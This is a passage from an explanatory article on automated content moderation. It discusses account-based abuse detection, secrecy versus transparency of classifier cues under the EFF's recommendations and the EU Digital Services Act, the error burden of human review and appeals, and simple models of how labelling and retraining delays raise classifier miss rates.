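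The system had run for more than two years when the paper appeared. Facebook estimated that it had reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27 per cent beyond what the company's other defences achieved, and saw no sign that attackers had adapted to it. Spammers adapted to word-based filters within months, so this is good evidence that such features are harder to fake. But it is a company's assessment of its own system, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

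Signals from an account's connections are easier to fake for someone who runs a whole network of fake accounts, because that person also controls the behaviour of many of the "friends". Social media bots can now imitate realistic patterns of followers too.

Account evidence also serves a different purpose from a toxicity classifier. Xu and colleagues excluded real people who use their own accounts to break the rules, so their system would do nothing about an ordinary user who posts a coded slur. Using the system to judge individual posts would also be unfair to some harmless people, since a person with badly behaved friends could look suspicious before writing anything.

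### Should operators disclose their cues?

Operators have good reason to keep their cues secret. People have used Wikipedia's public list of the signs of AI writing to hide those signs, and Sethi and Kantardzic's hidden model is useful only while adversaries don't know what it examines. But platforms often conceal far more than their cues. According to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, they have frequently refused to explain how they use automation, or have made misleading statements about it.

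Secrecy has drawbacks for the operator too. It doesn't stop a sender who can submit test messages, as Lowd and Meek showed, and it encourages rumours like those that led TikTok creators to avoid harmless words.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, wants much more openness. Its *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) recommends that companies tell people when and how they use automation, regularly audit their systems for bias, and publish assessments of how moderation affects human rights. It also recommends that lawmakers not require automated moderation, either explicitly or in effect.

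The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts, say whether automation was involved, and handle complaints. The Act also gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content. In July 2026, the EFF and ARTICLE 19, another free-expression group, commented on draft guidelines for this system (York, 2026, *EFF and ARTICLE 19 Submission to the European Commission on the DSA*).

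These demands conflict with secrecy less than they seem to, because an operator can explain a decision without revealing which words the classifier relies on. For example, a platform can tell a seller that software flagged an advertisement for breaking the rule against false medical claims, without disclosing how much weight the classifier gives the word "cures". The seller then knows what to change. Moderation models that apply a written policy make this easier, because the operator can publish the policy while keeping the model's scores secret.

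A notice that quotes the offending sentence tells users more than a bare verdict, but someone who posts hundreds of variants could still collect the notices and use them to learn how to evade the classifier. A platform could reduce this risk by limiting how many posts a new account can make, or by showing the detailed evidence only to auditors and to people who appeal. Withholding the evidence would make honest users wait longer for a full explanation.

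### Human review and appeals

Many people who need an explanation have done nothing wrong. Suppose a site receives a million posts a day, 10,000 of them harmful. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will flag 9,000 harmful posts and 19,800 harmless ones. If the site removes everything it flags, more than two thirds of the removals are mistakes.

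People could check each flagged post before the site removes it. At one minute per post, checking all 28,800 would take 480 hours, a full day's work for 60 reviewers. If the reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time, they would cut wrongful removals from 19,800 to 990, but they would also clear 450 harmful posts.

Appeals take less reviewer time because reviewers see only the cases that users contest, but they also help fewer people. If one in ten users with a wrongly removed post appeals, 17,820 harmless posts a day stay down even if every appeal succeeds.

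Classifier errors burden speakers of some languages more than others. York and McSherry cite leaked documents according to which Meta's software for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77 per cent of the time, presumably meaning that 77 per cent of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent. They also cite a 2025 report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found errors and inconsistencies in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired too few annotators who spoke the languages and partly because the languages themselves were changing. Retraining a classifier on such labels would repeat the errors.

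The EFF recommends that automation help human moderators, not replace them, and that people decide appeals promptly. Users should also be able to explain the context of their posts, which matters for posts that contain reclaimed slurs.

Reviewing is also hard on the people who do it. In the first part of the series, the EFF acknowledges that automation can spare moderators from looking at horrific material, often for low pay, although the people who label data for the models do much the same work. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), based on workshops with 33 moderation professionals from companies and civil society, attributes current failures partly to exploitative labour practices and chronic underinvestment in safety. Reviewers with too little time for each post will make more mistakes, which become training labels.

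Appeals produce useful labels, but only for posts the site has removed, not for harmful posts it missed. Retraining on successful appeals alone would make the classifier steadily more lenient, so operators also need user reports and random checks of posts that passed.

### What a delay in retraining costs

How quickly does all this have to happen? Under natural drift, the answer depends on how fast the classifier gets worse. Suppose its miss rate is m when its training data are fully up to date and rises by g each week after that. The operator retrains every T weeks, using labels that are already L weeks old. The classifier is then L weeks out of date just after retraining and L + T weeks out of date just before the next one, so

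average miss rate = m + g × (L + T/2)

Piet and colleagues' fixed detector went from missing 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks to missing 5.5 per cent in nine months, a rise of about 0.136 percentage points a week. For a site that receives 10,000 harmful texts a week, the formula gives:

| Retraining | Age of the newest labels | Average miss rate | Harmful texts missed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 1 week | 0.40% | 40 |
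| Every 4 weeks | 1 week | 0.61% | 61 |
| Every 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.02% | 102 |
| Every 26 weeks | 4 weeks | 2.51% | 251 |

A week's delay in labelling does twice as much harm as adding a week to the interval between retrainings, because it affects every day of the cycle. An operator who already retrains monthly may therefore gain more from faster labelling than from more frequent retraining. The straight-line formula probably overstates the harm from short delays. Piet and colleagues' detector, retrained every two months with correct labels, missed only 0.4 per cent of jailbreaks, while the formula predicts about 0.8 per cent even with no labelling delay.

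Adversarial shift is more abrupt. Suppose writers need a days to find wording that defeats the latest version of a classifier, and the operator then needs d days to notice, collect labels and retrain. The miss rate is m during the first period and M during the second, so

average miss rate = (a × m + d × M) / (a + d)

If m is 10 per cent, M is 80 per cent and writers need a week, the same site would miss:

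| Operator's delay | Average miss rate | Harmful texts missed each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19% | 1,875 |
| 1 week | 45% | 4,500 |
| 4 weeks | 66% | 6,600 |

The result depends on the ratio of the operator's delay to the time that writers need. Halving the delay from a week to three and a half days lowers the average from 45 to 33 per cent, and so does doubling the writers' time from one week to two. Secrecy, limits on test messages and features that are hard to fake can therefore help as much as faster retraining, if they slow writers down.

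The formula assumes that each retraining fully restores the classifier. Lowd and Meek's filters recovered against the good words they were retrained on, but fine-tuning barely helped the small language models in the Chinese moderation test. If retraining lowers the miss rate only from 80 to 70 per cent, cutting the delay from four weeks to one day lowers the average miss rate only from 78 to 71 per cent.
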